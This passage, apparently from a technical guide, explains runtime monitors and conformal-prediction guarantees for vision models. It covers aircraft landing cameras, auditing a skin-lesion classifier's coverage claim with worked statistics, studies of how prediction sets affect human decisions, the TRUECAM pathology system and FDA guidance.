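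Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check that satellite navigation uses to find faulty signals:

1. A network marks known points on the runway, such as its corners, and gives each coordinate a standard deviation.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these points and the runway's known dimensions.
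3. It calculates where the points should appear in the image from there, and divides the remaining discrepancies by the standard deviations.
4. If the sum of their squares is too large, it rejects the image.

With four corners, a limit of 9.2 would reject 1% of good images if the errors follow a bell curve and the standard deviations are right. The printed algorithm rejects an image when a probability density is above a threshold. This is backwards for four corners, because the density is highest when the points fit best.

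This check can't detect every error. Four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting a position and orientation uses six, leaving only two for the check. If the network marks a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit perfectly and the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway. More points would help detect only errors that distort the runway's shape.

A team can treat the model and its monitors as one system and bound that system's error rate. Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of 10,000 images from separate landings, and the monitors reject 190 of these along with 300 good images. Ten errors go undetected, so the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the rate of undetected errors is 0.17%. However, the pilot loses the camera's help on the 4.9% of images that the monitors reject. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test.

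Under European and US certification guidance for airliners, a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. For a two-hour flight, that is two in a billion per landing. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this rate directly would take about 1.5 billion landings without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making five landings a day, would need more than 800 years, and the count would restart after any change to the network.

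The experiments described here fall far short of that level. The calibrated runway boxes of Zouzou and colleagues contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of images. The guarantees for the robots and the simulated cars allow failures in 5% to 15% of runs or rooms, and even 5% is 25 million times the acceptable rate for landing an airliner.

The camera doesn't have to meet the requirement alone. Suppose an undetected camera error causes a crash only if a separate safeguard also fails, which happens one time in 100,000. The camera and its monitors can then be allowed one undetected error in 5,000 landings, and about 15,000 landings without such an error would be enough to show this. But multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Fog can mislead the camera and hide the runway from the pilot at once, so the engineers need evidence that the safeguard works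 in the conditions where the camera fails.

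## Checking and reporting a guarantee

Most users of an image classifier don't calibrate it themselves. A hospital, for example, may buy a skin-lesion classifier from a supplier who promises "90% coverage, guaranteed". The hospital then has to find out what the promise means and whether it holds for its own patients.

### Auditing the claim

1. Write out the guaranteed statement in full. The 90% should be how often the prediction set contains the true diagnosis, which is different from how often a single answer is right.
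2. Find out what the supplier averaged over. The average may include other hospitals, other diagnoses and, if the claim has no δ, other calibration sets that the supplier might have drawn.
3. Confirm that the supplier fixed the model, the image processing and the threshold before testing. Ask for a dated copy and the number of versions tried.
4. Draw fresh images at random from the hospital's own patients, including the blurred ones that a tidy dataset would leave out. Specialists should label them without seeing the prediction sets.
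5. Count patients, or clips for video, instead of images.
6. Compare the share covered with the claim, allowing for chance in both the calibration set and the new sample.

The exact wording of a guarantee matters because a prediction set can contain the true diagnosis and still lead to a harmful decision. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) describes a system that turns a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set and a recommended action. The system initially recommended no action for 4.68% of patients with abnormal chest X-rays. Adding a specific penalty for this error cut the rate to 0.54% but raised the average loss from the recommendations from 0.391 to 1.181, on a scale that the researchers set with clinicians.

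Li and Yu also used one part of the data to list candidate settings, froze the list, and then tested coverage and harmful actions on two other parts. They divided the 5% risk of a false certificate among all the tests. For skin lesions, they certified that at most 5% of severe cases would get a harmful recommendation. They did not certify this for squamous cell carcinoma alone, because the corrected upper limit on the rate of harmful recommendations was 21.6%, even though there were none in the 42 cases. To certify 5%, a single test with no correction would have needed 59 cases without an error, and theirs needed about 200.

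### A worked test

Suppose the supplier calibrated on about 1,000 images, and the hospital collects 1,000 new ones, each from a different patient. The prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 872 of them, or 87.2%.

The true coverage varies with the choice of calibration images, and the Beta distribution gives it a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Sampling error in the hospital's own images has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points too. The combined standard deviation is √(0.95² + 0.95²), or about 1.3 points, so the shortfall of 2.8 points is about two standard deviations. If the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, about 2.5% of hospitals would see a result this low, so it is a warning but not proof that the images have changed.

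The hospital also needs to know whether its own system covers 90% of its patients. It almost certainly doesn't, because the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its coverage is 88.9%, with 95% confidence. The supplier may still have told the truth, because a guarantee without δ allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the supplier had promised at least 90% coverage with δ = 0.01, the evidence against the claim would be stronger, because a result this low would occur at most about 1.3% of the time, with 1% for an unlucky calibration set and 0.25% for an unlucky audit.

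The hospital should first check for simple mistakes, such as a different software version or a different way of cropping the images, and see whether the 128 misses come mainly from one scanner, month or diagnosis. Then it should test a second sample, with its size fixed in advance, and analyse it separately. With 4,000 new patients, the combined standard deviation would fall to 1.06 points, and a second result of 87.2% would be 2.6 standard deviations below the target. A larger test sample wouldn't reduce the 0.95 points that come from calibration.

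The hospital can recalibrate before it has an explanation, using the 1,000 fresh images with δ = 0.05, which puts the threshold at the 916th smallest score. It then needs other images to test the new threshold.

The result would be much weaker evidence if the 1,000 images came from 250 patients with four images each. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. If the supplier's calibration images were grouped in the same way, the combined standard deviation would be 2.1 points and the shortfall only 1.3 standard deviations, so an auditor who treated the images as independent could wrongly accuse the supplier.

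### What to report

| Information | How leaving it out can mislead |
|---|---|
| Set sizes and the labels they contain | A system that lists every diagnosis for nearly all patients looks as good as one that usually gives a single correct diagnosis. |
| Coverage and set size for each class and group, with the number of patients | If 30 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, the sets can miss half of the melanomas while overall coverage is 90%. |
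| Source of the images and labels | A family doctor may rely on results from a specialist clinic with better cameras and different patients. |
| Dates of calibration and testing | Readers can't tell whether the test came before a change of scanner. |
| α, δ and the number of calibration patients | After calibration on 50 independent images, a "90%" system has an 11% chance of coverage below 85%. |
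| Share of images that the system rejects | If it rejects 30% of images, 90% coverage of the rest means that only 63% of all patients get a set with the true diagnosis. |
| Conditions that void the claim | Staff may keep relying on it after a software update or for children when the test included only adults. |

When there are many rare classes, the worst one will look bad partly by chance, so the report should state how low its score could fall by chance alone. Li and Yu label each claim as certified, descriptive or unsupported, so that a good average can't be used to support a claim about a small group.

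The size of a prediction set alone doesn't show whether its extra labels are plausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares prediction sets for cervical cells with the labels that several experts gave each image. The three conformal methods it tested reliably included the true class but often added unlikely classes. A doctor might reasonably consider two similar abnormalities, but an implausible third one could lead to unnecessary tests.

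### Do prediction sets help people decide?

Someone still has to choose one answer from the set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the connection between coverage and good decisions is unclear. Controlled experiments have found benefits, but not in every situation.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks, with either no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three. The tasks were recognizing objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. In every task, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given the top three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of the participants'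 scores. Conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster.

Much of the benefit probably came from smaller sets, since the conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels rather than three. In the emotion task, people were right 55.4% of the time with the model's top three answers, 59.1% with the conformal sets, and 56.9% with larger sets from another conformal method. The model alone was right 67.2% of the time. It also beat people with conformal sets at classifying names, but not at recognizing objects.

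The experiment didn't include people who saw only the model's top answer, which is what most classifiers provide. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) made that comparison with 600 people, who each labelled 16 images using ImageNet's thousand labels. Some images were ordinary photographs, and others had added blur, snow or frost.

| Images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
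|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Altered, easy for the model | | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, sets averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, sets averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets were most useful when the model's top answer was usually wrong. But for the hard images with the largest sets, people did just as well without help. The sets' overall three-point advantage over the top answer may be larger than it would be in practice, because the researchers deliberately made half the images hard. On easy altered images, the top answer worked better, perhaps partly because people could see the model's confidence in its top answers but not in the labels in the conformal sets.

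People also overlook correct labels. When people given conformal sets answered wrongly on the unaltered images, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

People can get more from the sets if they are required to choose from them. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. People alone were 76.0% accurate, and the classifier alone was 84.8% accurate. People who had to choose from the set did better than those who could also pick another label. This requirement may raise average accuracy, but it would be dangerous in a clinic, because a doctor who recognized a melanoma couldn't report it if the set left it out.

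*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar restriction to a wildfire game with 1,600 players. Players scored about 30% higher when an AI agent narrowed their choices than players without help, and over 2% higher than the agent alone. The narrowed action sets had no coverage guarantee. The researchers chose the size of these sets by measuring how well people played. Choosing α this way is also sensible when the aim is better decisions.

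Prediction sets can help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 600 people did three tasks, including identifying a person's occupation from a photograph. Some got sets calibrated with one threshold, and others got sets calibrated with a separate threshold for each age group to equalize coverage. With one threshold, the sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and 8% for photographs of older people. With separate thresholds, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people, though that fall could be due to chance. Equal coverage required much larger sets for the harder groups, and larger sets helped less. In all three tasks, separate thresholds made the benefit more unequal.

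The paper recommends equalizing set sizes across groups rather than coverage. That would be risky for a diagnosis that doctors must not miss, because one group's sets could then leave it out more often. Hospitals should know both the coverage and the set size for each group.

These experiments with prediction sets mostly recruited members of the public online, so the results may not apply to doctors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians, but with a system that withheld some of its predictions instead of giving sets. Withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the damage from automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's wrong advice, but increased false negatives. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would probably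 do worse.

### TRUECAM

TRUECAM, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, is software added to an existing model that classifies lung cancers from scanned tissue slides. It combines a conformal guarantee that limits errors with referral of uncertain cases to a pathologist. According to PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the work, TRUECAM also detects slides outside the model's scope and removes ambiguous regions.

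The researchers tested the method with five models on slides from two cancer research consortia and a Hong Kong hospital, and on a set of deliberately unsuitable slides. Vanderbilt Health, whose researchers took part, reports that error rates reliably met the targets set in advance. The hospital slides make this result more convincing than a test on the consortia's slides alone, but they don't establish the error rate at a hospital that stains its tissue differently.

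Removing unsuitable slides leaves a conformal guarantee valid if the same fixed filter applies to the calibration slides and the new ones, but the guarantee then covers only the slides that pass. If coverage is 95% and 40% of those slides get more than one label and go to a pathologist, up to 8.3% of the automatic diagnoses could still be wrong. This is because the errors, which affect 5% of the slides that pass, could all fall among the 60% diagnosed automatically.

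The two institutions' announcements don't give the coverage, the number of patients or the share of cases referred, so a hospital considering TRUECAM should get these figures from the researchers. PolyU expects the system to lighten pathologists' workloads, but the computational experiments it describes can't show this, because the workload depends on how many slides pathologists still have to examine and how they respond to the system's answers.

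### What medical guidance asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends what manufacturers should include in applications to market devices that use AI, and covers design, development, deployment and maintenance. Its appendices include an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for its users. The table above would fit in such a card. But the recommendations are non-binding, and the FDA marked the draft as not for implementation, so a hospital that wants a coverage guarantee should write it into the purchase contract.

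A guideline may also require something weaker than an error bound. FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, requires models to provide calibrated uncertainty, according to Kladny and colleagues. They also call for reporting practices that explain to doctors and regulators what a conformal guarantee means in use, including how it depends on the calibration set.

Recalibrating after a failed audit changes the device's answers, so the manufacturer may need the regulator's approval. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer that expects to recalibrate for each hospital could specify in its plan how many patients it will use, how it will choose the threshold,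 and what result would make it withdraw the coverage claim.
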